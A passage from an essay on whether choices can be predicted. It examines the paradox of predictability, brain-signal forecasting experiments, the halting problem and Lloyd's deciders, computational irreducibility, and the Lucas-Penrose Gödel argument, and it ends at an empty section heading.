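Rummens and Cuypers rebuilt the argument so that the chooser has almost nothing to calculate. Their predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time, t<sub>1</sub>. The chooser sees the slip and then chooses 0 or 1 at a later time, t<sub>2</sub>. Call the number on the slip P and the chooser's action A. The predictor's task is to make them equal:

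P = A

The chooser always does the opposite of what the slip says:

A = not-P

Putting the second equation into the first gives the task that the predictor actually faces:

P = not-P

The chooser picks 1 if the predictor writes 0, and 0 if it writes 1, so neither prediction can be correct. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, because determinism seemed to guarantee that a well-informed predictor would succeed.

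More knowledge does not help the predictor get the choice right. Suppose everyone knows that the predictor writes 0 whenever it cannot find a solution. Then everyone, including the predictor, can infer that the chooser will pick 1. But if the predictor writes 1 instead, the chooser will pick 0.

*One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2025) describes a timed version, based on an example of Richard Holton's. A superintelligent computer must predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon, and must press the button of that colour at 11:59. It has unlimited computing power, knows every physical law, and has been told that the device in front of it is designed to make it fail. A small circuit detects which button the computer presses and lights the other bulb.

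Lewis and Richardson's objection does not apply to this circuit, because the circuit doesn't have to repeat the computer's reasoning. Rummens and Cuypers still consider how speed might matter if each side kept responding to the other. If both calculate at finite speeds, the faster one wins, and one can describe a faster chooser for any predictor. This shows that no embedded predictor can forecast everything, which is only the weaker of the two conclusions. If both are infinitely fast, the forecast switches between 0 and 1 without settling, because P = not-P has no solution.

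The predictor always wins only if it is infinitely fast and the chooser is not. But the chooser may be as fast as we like, so the predictor may have to wait until a tiny fraction of a second before the act, when the chooser has no time left to react. Rummens and Cuypers answer that the predictor has then merely waited and has not predicted anything. Their fixed time t<sub>1</sub> rules out such waiting by leaving the chooser a definite interval to read the slip and pick the other number.

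Their version therefore provides a single chooser who defeats every predictor, which Lewis and Richardson said Scriven could not have without his premise. But it covers only forecasts that the chooser sees. If the manager seals his forecast in an envelope until Saturday, it may well be right, and Scriven had hoped to exclude just this sort of secret prediction.

### A machine as the chooser

Scriven's title mentions human behaviour, but he pointed out that a programmer could easily program a computer to defy forecasts. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light that flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green" and green when someone feeds it "red". Newton's laws allow such a box, and so would any other deterministic laws that allow simple switches. So defying a forecast does not require consciousness, free will or an exception to the laws of nature.

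The box's designer specified everything it will do in a two-line table before anyone made a forecast. Its behaviour is lawful and computable, but it still falsifies every forecast that someone feeds into it. If a person did the same, that would not be evidence that human choice is non-algorithmic.

Unlike the box, people do not usually defy a forecast just for the sake of it. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people reject a forecast when they learn something besides the forecast itself that gives them a reason to. The nurse may not mind that her manager expects her to stay, but she may leave if she hears that he has refused her a pay rise because he is so sure of her. Someone who learns that a forecast rests on a social or biological influence over her preferences may also decide that she no longer wants to act on those preferences. Rummens and Cuypers call this ability to reject a forecast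 "take-it-or-leave-it control", and a deterministic mechanism could provide it. They conjecture that it is part of what makes people free, but they leave the argument for another occasion.

### Why the predictor fails

According to Rummens and Cuypers, the problem is that an embedded predictor's forecast is itself an event in the universe. Determinism already fixes both what the predictor writes (P) and what the chooser does (A). Requiring P and A to match adds a third equation for only two unknowns, and such a set of equations need not have a solution. An observer outside the universe would make a separate forecast, P\*, which affects nothing. That adds a third unknown, so this observer can always set P\* equal to A.

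One of the two reasons Ismael gives for the predictor's failure is that nothing inside the universe can know its total state, an obstacle that also faces Laplace's intelligence. But this cannot explain the failure, because a predictor that ignored everything beyond the table would still know how the box responds to each input, and it would still fail. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, makes a similar objection to explanations that rely on small measurement errors. One could build the device so that small errors don't matter, for instance with a lever that works anywhere within a certain range.

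Ismael's other reason is that the forecast interferes with what it forecasts. Facts about the past affect the colour of the light only through the forecast, so the predictor must first predict its own prediction. Once it has, it has a reason to change that prediction. This is very close to what Rummens and Cuypers say, and it does explain why the predictor gets the colour wrong.

Ismael adds that the same loop can work in a chooser's favour. If someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be true. Similarly, when the nurse answers the question "What shall I decide?", she cannot be mistaken, because her answer is the decision, although she may later fail to carry it out. She can decide without the evidence that other people would need to forecast her decision.

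Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to computation. As Takács reports his argument, the paradox arises when the chooser can run the same procedure that the predictor uses, whether or not the chooser sees the forecast. The chooser can then run the procedure on itself and do the opposite of the result, much as in Turing's proof about the halting problem. Even a disembodied predictor outside the universe would fail if it made its forecasts with an algorithm that something in the universe could also run. Stefan Rummens has replied that this example is too artificial to tell us much about human agents. The coloured lights also count against Gijsbers's account as a general diagnosis, since an algorithm could work out everything about them.

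Takács sides with Gijsbers but thinks the basic problem is self-prediction. Takács takes from Karl Popper the idea that predictor and chooser form a single system once a forecast affects the chooser, so the predictor has to forecast its own behaviour. In Takács's example, Peter has a computer that deduces his future decision from the state of his brain and the laws of nature. Reading the result on a screen changes his brain, so the forecast is based on a state his brain is no longer in. A new calculation would take that change into account, but reading the new result would change his brain again, and the same would happen with every later forecast.

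This argument needs an extra assumption. Peter's brain certainly changes when he reads that he will order tea, but he may still order tea. The forecast fails only if the change alters his decision, as it would if he were contrary. Takács presents the result as a refutation of "scientific determinism", which includes the claim that someone could in principle calculate every event in advance. The contrary cases are enough to refute that claim, but they don't count against determinism itself. Takács regards the refutation as one necessary condition for free will, but does not offer it as proof that people have free will.

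There may be nothing left to explain. Dorst reports that Garrett and Joaquin hold this view, because the description of a perfect predictor revealing a correct forecast to a working box of this kind contradicts itself. Dorst grants that we cannot demand an explanation of a logical impossibility but would prefer to have one, as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. He defends an answer that Ismael once gave and later dropped. If laws of nature only summarise everything that ever happens, as followers of Hume believe, then they partly depend on what the box will do, so a predictor cannot yet know them. That would explain the impossibility only to people who accept this view of laws, whereas the point about three equations and two unknowns holds on any view of laws.

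### Forecasts that people read about themselves

In papers beginning in 1960, Donald MacKay asked whether the person would be right to believe the forecast. Suppose that the nurse's brain is as mechanical as clockwork, and that scientists who observe it without disturbing it write down what she will decide. Their forecast describes her brain without the belief that the forecast is correct. If she came to believe it, her brain would be different, and the forecast might no longer fit. MacKay concluded that she is not bound to accept it, and that her choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it. Rummens and Cuypers object that he treats a forecast as true only if it would hold whether or not she saw or believed it. By that standard, no statement about what people will do could be true, since what they do depends partly on what they have seen and believe. Their objection is a good one,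 because MacKay has shown only that she could not have relied on the forecast, and it can still be true.

Alvin Goldman asked in 1968 whether a person could read a complete and correct account of his own life, a "book of life", without falsifying it. He thought this could happen in some deterministic universes. The reader might come to a sentence saying that he will now put the book down and make coffee, and do so because he wanted coffee anyway. Rummens and Cuypers agree that nothing rules out such a book. Sometimes a forecast comes true after the person has reacted to it, and a reader who always obeyed the book would fulfil every line. But for an ordinary reader, every sentence would have to stay true after he read it. If he was in the mood one afternoon to do the opposite of whatever he read, no author could write a true sentence about that afternoon for him to read beforehand. They therefore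 regard the book as a "quirky exception". Goldman's example still shows that telling people what they will do does not by itself make the forecast wrong.

### Forecasts from brain signals

Scriven's predictor has all the information relevant to the choice. Neuroscientists have tried to forecast simple choices from much less information, and their results give some idea of how early a forecast could be made and for how long afterwards a person could still defy it.

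*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which people lay in a scanner and watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. They pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they made up their minds. On average, they pressed the button about 22 seconds into each trial, and in nearly nine cases out of ten they placed the decision within the last second before the movement.

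Soon and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. They trained a computer program to tell "left" trials from "right" trials by the pattern of activity in a small patch of brain, and repeated this for many patches and at several points in time before and after the press. Two regions carried information about the coming choice well before people reported deciding. The signal appeared first in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, seven seconds before the reported decision. Because blood responds slowly, the researchers estimated that the underlying nerve activity occurred up to ten seconds before it.

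The accuracy was modest, although newspapers found the ten seconds striking. The graphs for these early signals show the program right between 50 and 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did considerably better with signals from the motor cortex, but only once people were carrying out the movement. The timing of the press was also partly predictable, up to five seconds ahead and mainly from areas that prepare movements.

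*Free will debates*, a critical paper from 2010, points out that a weak early signal can be read in several ways, although most people, and especially the press, take it to show the brain secretly making the decision. The signal might reflect a slight leaning towards one hand that the person often does not follow. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* concludes that the experiment gives no good reason to abandon the view that nothing determines which of two equally good options a person picks. An accuracy below 60 per cent is consistent with that view, but equally consistent with a deterministic process that the scanner measures badly.

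Nobody told the people in the scanner what the program predicted, so they could not deliberately do the opposite. In a 2008 press release distributed by the German science news service idw, the researchers said they still needed to find out whether a person could reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared.

In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues studied a closely related question with a game in which people played against a machine. They used the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that begins before a voluntary movement. Electrodes on the scalp can detect it in real time, which makes it much more useful in a contest than blood flow. According to *Free Will and Neuroscience*, players waited about two seconds after a green light came on and could then press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if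 they pressed it before a red light came on as the signal to stop.

In the first phase the red light came on at random. The researchers used the brain recordings from that phase to train a program to recognise a coming movement. In the next phase the program switched on the red light when it detected one. In the last phase the players knew the program was predicting their movements and tried to beat it. The program was far from perfect, and it predicted only whether and when a player would move, since there was just one movement to make.

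The players could often stop after the readiness potential had begun. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a later summary of the group's work, they could cancel the movement if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before it was due to start, but if the light came later, they moved anyway. So a readiness potential is not yet an irreversible decision, and a forecast based on it can fail because the player sees the red light. In roughly the last 200 milliseconds, however, the player can't make the forecast fail, even if the machine reveals it. Rummens and Cuypers dismissed this case as waiting, and the experiment measured how long it lasts.

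The time between the point of no return and the movement is uncertain. The Berlin summary warns that the point of no return probably varies between trials and that it may be impossible to tell in a single trial whether a person has passed it, so it advises against letting the prediction system trigger any critical action. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate by Matsuhashi and Hallett of about 130 milliseconds. They used a different method, interrupting people with a signal and having them notice whether they were already intending to move. The interruption may itself disturb the intention.

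A more general criticism of both experiments is that it made no difference to anyone whether a person pressed left or right, or moved a foot now or two seconds later. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments in which the readiness potential seemed to be absent when people made deliberate choices instead of arbitrary ones. If that is right, the signal used to predict the players' movements may not exist in a case like the nurse's. She has until Friday to change her mind, and her hand movement reaches the point of no return only when she signs the letter.

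## Decisions that cannot be worked out faster than they are made

Suppose now that the nurse is not contrary and her manager never shows her his forecast. His only difficulty is finishing it before she signs. Some forecasts have a shortcut. An astronomer, for example, needs much less than a year to calculate where Jupiter will be next year. If a choice has no shortcut, a predictor could know every law and every fact about the chooser and still learn the outcome no sooner than the chooser does. The mathematical argument that such choices exist starts from Turing's proof about machines that may never stop.

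### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. Other programs are harder to judge. One might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, that there is no such number, is false. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will show this, but no amount of running will show that a program never stops. The halting problem is to find a single algorithm that correctly reports, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop on that input.

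No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were one, called H. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H reports that it would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that it would run forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports, so H is wrong about D. The same construction gives a counterexample to any other proposed algorithm.

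D does what Gijsbers's contrary chooser does: it runs the predictor's own procedure on itself and then does the opposite.

### A table of deciders

The physicist Seth Lloyd applied this reasoning to choices in *A Turing test for free will* (2013). He assumes that physical laws govern everything that makes decisions and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws, a premise that some philosophers reject. Each "decider" then corresponds to a Turing machine that receives a yes-or-no question and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. A dog that has to fight or flee also counts as a decider.

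No single algorithm can report, for every decider and every question, what the decider will answer or that it will never answer. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A small table shows the reasoning, which mathematicians call a diagonal argument.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
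| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |

The diagonal from the top left is yes, no, yes. Reversing each answer gives no, yes, no, which matches no row of the table because it differs from the first decider's row on question 1, the second's on question 2 and the third's on question 3. This is unsurprising in such a small table, since three questions allow eight patterns of answers and only three deciders are listed. But the same method works for an endless table with a row for every possible decider.

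Such a table is possible because every program is a finite text, so we can number all the programs, and the questions too. Suppose an algorithm could fill in every square, including those where a decider never answers. A programmer could then build a new decider that uses this algorithm. Given question k, it would look up decider k's answer to that question and give the opposite, or say yes if decider k never answers. The new decider is also a program, so it has its own numbered row in the table. On the question with that number, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so the algorithm cannot exist.

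Many decisions remain predictable. Lloyd argues that one can predict some deciders all the time and all deciders some of the time, but not all deciders all the time. He adds that there is no general way to find out beforehand which decisions are predictable. Even if mistakes are allowed, any given prediction algorithm must fail in some fraction of cases, though better algorithms can make that fraction smaller and smaller.

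### Deciders with a deadline

The nurse has to answer by Friday, and Lloyd acknowledges that the decisions of deciders with a time limit are computable. If silence after a certain number of steps counts as "no", running a copy of the decider for that many steps shows what it will answer. Lloyd therefore gives a second proof, about how long the calculation takes, using a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965.

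Let T be the number of steps a decider may take. It can be larger for longer programs and longer questions, but a formula fixes it in advance. Every square of the table now contains yes or no. Write f(d, k) for the answer that decider d gives to question k within its limit. The reversed diagonal is then

g(k) = NOT f(k, k)

Suppose some method could work out any value of f within the limit T. Swapping yes and no takes almost no extra work, so g could finish within the limit too. Then g would be one of the time-limited deciders, with its own number and row. Its answer to the question with that number would have to be both f(g, g), because f gives every decider's answers correctly, and NOT f(g, g), because Lloyd defined g that way. No answer can be both, so any general method must take longer than the decider does for at least some decisions.

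Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a machine can still compute g in a number of steps that grows no faster than the square of T.

Lloyd sums up the result as "You can't short cut the decision making process", which is more than he proved. If a decider counts to a million and then answers yes to every question, anyone who reads its program can predict the answer without counting. Lloyd also writes that predicting people takes, on average, at least as much computation as they put into deciding, but he proved only that hard cases exist, not how hard the average case is. His hard case is a decider that runs the predictor's own method and reverses the result. Nobody has shown that a nurse weighing night shifts against pay does this.

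"Time" in this theorem also means the number of steps, not hours or days. If a computer could run steps a hundred times as fast as the nurse's brain, it would simulate the four days from Monday to Friday in 58 minutes if it needed one step for each of hers, and in under ten hours if it needed ten. It would also have to know what news would reach her during the week. Lloyd imagines such a simulation and thinks it would be demoralising to have a computer present him with his decision before he had reached it.

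The theorem is about a single method that works for all deciders. Like the limit that Lewis and Richardson accepted, it does not show that any particular chooser escapes every predictor. A model fitted to one person may be both fast and accurate. For example, Lloyd and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe for years. He would study the menu at length and feel that he might order anything, but then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order because she remembered his earlier lunches, so she did not need to simulate his brain.

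Lloyd's argument is more persuasive about predicting oneself. If the nurse wonders on Monday what she will decide, she has no faster brain to work it out with. If she goes through all the considerations, she is making the decision early rather than predicting it. Lloyd proves a version of this for deciders that can answer questions about themselves. They cannot answer every question about their own decisions within the time they need to make those decisions. He thinks this is why people feel free, whether or not the world is deterministic. He is explaining only the feeling, and he grants that a neuroscientist who monitors someone's brain might know her decision before she does.

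The "Turing test" in Lloyd's title is a set of four questions that deciders ask themselves. Am I a decider? Could a computer in principle simulate the way I reason? Can I model my own behaviour and that of others? Can I predict my own decisions? Anything that answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it has only two internal states and cannot model itself, but Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system might pass. He says that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying, which is too strong. His theorems show that a decider cannot predict every one of its decisions, but a man who has refused cigarettes for twenty years can honestly predict that he will refuse one tomorrow.

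### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram reached a similar view of choice by experimenting with simple programs. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome without going through almost as many steps as the process takes. A rule that multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number is reducible, because one step of the same form gives the result of a thousand repetitions.

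Most of Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its neighbours. If every cell copies the one to its left, the pattern after a thousand steps is the same pattern a thousand places further to the right, and nobody needs to draw the rows in between. Wolfram shows three automata side by side. Two settle into simple repetition, so their later rows are easy to work out. The third shows no such regularity, and he concludes that the only effective way to find its outcome seems to be to run it.

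Unlike chaos, irreducibility is an obstacle even for someone who knows the exact starting state. The halting problem applies to questions about the eventual outcome, such as whether a pattern will die out, repeat itself or grow for ever. For one of the patterns Wolfram discusses, 36 steps are enough to find out, but no general method can answer such questions for every pattern.

Wolfram then applies the idea to people. Nerve cells presumably follow definite laws, but he "strongly" suspects that the behaviour of the whole brain corresponds to an irreducible computation, and he takes this to be the origin of "the apparent freedom of human will". Someone watching one of his more complicated automata might say that it decides what to do, although every cell in it follows a simple rule. He thinks that in practice people call a thing free mainly because they cannot readily predict it.

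The suspicion may be right, but the pictures are weak evidence for it. As Turing's Manchester program illustrates, people can fail to find a pattern that is there, and they can miss a shortcut in the same way. Wolfram also gave no exact definition of irreducibility. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed that a function is irreducible if every efficient way of computing its value for n essentially has to compute its values for 1 through n − 1 as well. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, point out that it is unclear how many functions meet this definition.

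Even if the brain is irreducible in detail, some of what it does may be easy to predict. Astronomers calculate the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some automata that seem irreducible cell by cell follow a simpler, predictable rule when viewed in larger blocks. Whether the nurse leaves or stays is a single yes-or-no fact about a very detailed process. Her manager might predict her choice correctly without being able to calculate the state of any of her nerve cells on Friday.

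### Apparent freedom and actual freedom

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord accepts Wolfram's explanation of why people believe they are free, but denies that it gives any reason to think they are. In his chapter of *Irreducibility and Computational Equivalence* (Zenil 2013), he imagines that Bob is a Turing machine with one tape for perceiving and another for thinking. Alice knows all of Bob's rules, but has no formula for his state at an arbitrary later time. If she thinks anyone she cannot predict in this way is free, she will think Bob is free.

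Bringsjord overstates Alice's difficulty when he says that no computable function gives Bob's later states. If she knew what Bob would perceive, she could compute his state at any step, though only by following his rules up to that step. Bringsjord's objection to Wolfram does not depend on this mistake. Someone who doesn't know the choreography of a puppet show can't predict how a puppet will be standing when the next act begins, but the puppet is not free. Alice can also predict Bob's next state whenever she knows his present one, so nothing seems to be up to him.

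The puppet example makes the same point as Rummens and Cuypers make about simple machines, and Wolfram, who wrote only of apparent freedom, had not denied it. The point about Bob's next state will persuade fewer people. Bringsjord is a libertarian, and a compatibilist would reply that Bob's state depends on his own rules, which may be all it takes for a choice to be up to him. Philosophers who do not require indeterminism can still agree that prediction is the wrong test. List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that we should ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to see an AI system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives, not whether it is unpredictable.

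### The cook and the safe

The physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller wanted to address actual freedom and thought Wolfram and Lloyd had paid too much attention to speed. They imagine a cook, John, who decides each morning which of several thousand breakfasts to make. Some days he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night a machine scans his apartment and his brain in perfect detail. The experimenters lock the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what he will do. Krumm and Müller assume that physics is deterministic and computable, so the simulated John also makes the omelette.

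The experimenters might tell John that his feelings this morning made no difference, because the safe contained only facts about last night. An earlier version of the paper, Krumm and Müller (2021), *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, considers both a simulation that finishes before breakfast and one that finishes after it. John has the same reason to worry in each case, so the simulation's speed cannot be what matters. Krumm and Müller suggest that it matters whether the computer could have derived John's choice of the omelette without representing his thoughts of his wife. If it could have used some unrelated method, John may be right to worry. If every successful simulation must contain a counterpart of those thoughts, then they were indispensable to the result. If John is the pattern of thoughts and feelings rather than the particular matter in his skull, he was the source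 of the decision recorded in the safe as well as the one he made in the kitchen.

They call this property computational sourcehood. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other machine and an input, and produces the output that the other machine would have produced. They conjecture that, for a large class of machines, every universal machine can do this on most inputs only by passing through exact copies of the simulated machine's successive states. The universal machines in textbooks work this way, repeatedly looking up the simulated machine's next instruction and carrying it out on a copy of its tape.

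Krumm and Müller have not yet proved the conjecture or found an exact statement of it. One of their examples is a machine that calculates an enormous prime number, ignores it and outputs nothing. A universal machine could be built to recognise this program and output nothing straight away, so the conjecture has to exclude machines that do such pointless work.

It is harder to define what counts as containing a copy. Requiring only that some computable procedure can read the simulated machine's states off the simulating one is too permissive, because a machine that only counts 1, 2, 3 and so on would then contain a copy of everything. When the count reaches 500, the procedure can run the simulated machine for 500 steps itself and report the result. Requiring the procedure to be fast does not prevent this. Requiring it to be simple would exclude some real copies, because a universal machine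 could simulate John step by step while keeping nearly all of its record encrypted, so that no simple procedure could read it.

Krumm and Müller most recently propose that the procedure must preserve structure. If two states of the simulated machine differ only slightly, the states that represent them should also differ only slightly. This requirement excludes the clock, but they have no general definition of a slight difference.

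Even a proof of the conjecture would not cover all actual predictors, because the conjecture is about machines that can reproduce the output of every program exactly. Lloyd's wife, for example, predicted only one man's lunch orders. The table of 1,024 answers to job offers would match all the nurse's choices within its range without containing any of her reasons, although someone might have had to simulate her to fill it in. John could therefore be the source of his breakfasts in Krumm and Müller's sense and still be easy to predict from his shopping.

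Some philosophers would reject even a proven version as an account of freedom. Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, objects that having to simulate a person to predict their choices is not enough for freedom if a complete earlier mechanism already fixes what the person does. Krumm and Müller's proposal is for compatibilists, who require only that the mechanism be the person's own.

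### Azadi's derivation of autonomy

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) makes the much bolder claim that any truly autonomous system must be undecidable from outside, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question about its future behaviour. The paper argues that this undecidability separates autonomous systems from all others.

The definition of autonomy is permissive. An autonomous agent must have internal states that do not depend only on what it is currently sensing, act partly on its internal logic, and be able to sense and change its surroundings. A thermostat that waits ten minutes before turning the heating back on appears to qualify, since it has a timer, acts partly on what the timer shows, and both measures and changes the temperature. Yet it has only a few internal states, and anyone who knows the temperatures can work out everything it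 will do.

Azadi derives undecidability from this definition by adding that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. In the proof, the agent is given internal states and rules that make it behave like a universal Turing machine, with the environment as its tape. By the halting problem, no algorithm can tell, for every starting state, whether such an agent will ever reach a halting state. But this construction shows only that a universal machine can fit the definition, not that everything that fits the definition is a universal machine. Adding arbitrary goals would prove the stronger claim only if those goals included carrying out any computation, and in that case the proof would assume its conclusion.

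The step from undecidability to irreducibility also fails. Azadi supposes a quick way to calculate the agent's state at any later time and tries to derive a contradiction. But someone with this shortcut could only check one time after another, and if the agent never halts, they would never find that out. So the shortcut would not solve the halting problem, and there is no contradiction. Azadi also refers to particular starting states for which the question is undecidable, but no such states exist, because some algorithm always gives the right answer to a single yes-or-no question, as with Friday's decision.

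Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility is also a problem, because it excludes long computations by short programs, which are exactly what Wolfram had in mind. It requires that the shortest program for getting from the input to the output be about as long, in bits, as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program already gets from the input to the output, so the shortest program cannot be longer than that one. If the process's program is 1,000 bits long and runs for a million steps, the shortest program is at most 1,000 bits long, but to meet the definition it would have to be about a million.

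The paper also states, as part of a definition, that AI systems cannot have genuine agency, however complex they are. The theorems don't support this, since the agent in them is itself a Turing machine. Azadi does acknowledge that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, while real systems have strict limits, as the nurse does with her deadline.

Clech argues from agency to computational difficulty, rather than the reverse. Clech starts from an account of agency on which several futures are open until the act settles which one becomes real. With some further premises, including that each act leaves a short record from which anyone can quickly verify what was done, Clech derives that P is not equal to NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method for finding them. Clech does not claim to have shown that human decisions satisfy those premises.

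## Arguments that choosing is not computation at all

Lloyd's theorems and Krumm and Müller's story of the safe both assume that a computer could in principle simulate a person. If that assumption is wrong, the nurse's choices might follow laws of nature without matching the output of any program, however large or slow. Some writers argue for this from logic, and others from biology or the mathematics of complex systems.

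### The physical Church-Turing thesis

Church's thesis is about procedures that a person could carry out by rote. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the much stronger principle that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A slightly weaker version, the physical Church-Turing thesis, holds that a computer can simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy. It implies that some program, given a good enough description of the nurse's brain and everything that reaches it during the week, would output "leave" if she is going to leave, or the right probabilities if there is real chance in her brain.

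The main support for the thesis is the success of physics. Computers can approximate solutions to the equations physicists use, usually more closely with more digits and smaller steps. Mathematicians have described physical systems for which some questions are undecidable, but Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, point out that every such proof relies on some form of infinity, such as unlimited precision. The proofs are rigorous, but they are about models, and nobody knows whether these infinities exist in nature.

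The thesis that choosing is not computation is still a conjecture. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands take radioactive decay as evidence that something in nature is not computable, because no algorithm can predict when an atom will decay. But a computer with a source of random numbers can reproduce the statistics of decay, so this example gives little reason to think that brains can do anything useful that computers can't.

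Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also describe how Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design electronic controllers for a robot that steered by sight. The search adjusted the transistors on a real chip and the connections between them. The resulting circuit did noticeably worse when the researchers moved it to another chip, or even to another part of the same one, because it relied on physical quirks of the place where it had evolved. The researchers also tried to write algorithmic equivalents, but these failed to produce the same behaviour. Brains may depend on their material in a similar way. But the experiment shows only that an adequate description can be very hard to find, and Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands suggest that a full account of the chip's physics might provide one.

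The claim that choosing "is not computation" can also mean only that the brain doesn't run a program. A Watt governor, for example, keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with spinning weights that open and close a valve. A computer can simulate the governor, but the governor isn't running a program. Someone who makes this weaker claim about the brain can still accept that a program would match everything the nurse does. The arguments below matter here only if they show that no program could match it.

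### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument of this kind starts from the theorem that Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. A machine can apply such rules, so it can print the system's theorems one after another. The theorem's proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a formal system F that includes ordinary arithmetic, and suppose that it is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
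2. Give every formula and every proof in F a number, so that statements about what F can prove become statements about numbers.
3. Construct a formula G that is true exactly when F cannot prove G.
4. If F could prove G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable. But that amounts to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent.
5. So F cannot prove G, and therefore G is true.

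The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas applied this to people in a 1961 article and in his book *The Freedom of the Will* (1970). Suppose someone claims that a machine is an exact model of Lucas's mind. In a passage that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes, Lucas holds that it is "of the essence of being a machine" to be a concrete instance of a formal system, so the mathematical statements the machine can produce are the theorems of some system F. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the formula G for F is true, but the machine cannot prove it. Lucas concludes that the machine is not an exact model of his mind. If its builder adds G as an axiom, the new machine has another formula that it cannot prove, and Lucas can repeat the argument.

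Lucas used this against determinism. He thought that if physical laws fixed everything a mathematician will ever write, someone could in principle calculate it all, and a machine doing that calculation would be of the kind he had ruled out. The step from determinism to calculability fails even if the rest of his argument succeeds, because a deterministic process need not be computable. At most, Lucas has shown that people are not both deterministic and computable.

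The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later works. In one version, he supposes that he is F and adds this supposition to F to make a slightly stronger system, F′. Since he trusts his own reasoning, he must believe that F′ proves only truths. He can then see that the Gödel formula for F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it, and he concludes, "I deduce that I cannot be F after all." Penrose accepts that the brain is physical, so he has to reject the physical Church-Turing thesis. He suggests that understanding depends on a non-computable process that physicists will describe once they have a theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity.

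The standard reply is that neither of them can show his own reasoning to be consistent. Gödel's proof establishes that G is true *if* F is consistent, and as Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, the machine can prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, Lucas has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if Lucas is such a system, he can't prove his own consistency any more than the machine can.

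Even good logicians can be wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system from which he hoped to derive arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him it contained a contradiction. Mathematicians now have good reasons to trust that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, so they can accept the Gödel formula for those axioms. But Lucas needs to do the same for a system that captures everything he could ever come to assert. Its description would be enormously long, and he might not recognise it as a description of himself.

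Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, while people withdraw a statement when they find that it leads to a contradiction. But an engineer could build a machine that also withdraws such statements, and this would not prove the machine consistent. Penrose instead considered only what mathematicians accept after careful checking. But David Chalmers argued in 1995 that a reasoner who claims to know that all its own reasoning is sound runs into a contradiction whether or not it is a machine. The contradiction Penrose found may therefore come from his assumption that his own reasoning is sound rather than from the assumption that he is F.

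C. H. Whiteley made the point more simply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this hardly shows that their minds work on different principles from his.

AI systems have become very good at mathematics. In November 2026 people working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The following month Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that the model found a counterexample and that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers. Since a program found that argument,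 very advanced mathematical discovery does not require a non-algorithmic mind. This does not directly refute Lucas, who claimed only that each machine has some formula of its own that it cannot prove.

### What matters before any rule applies

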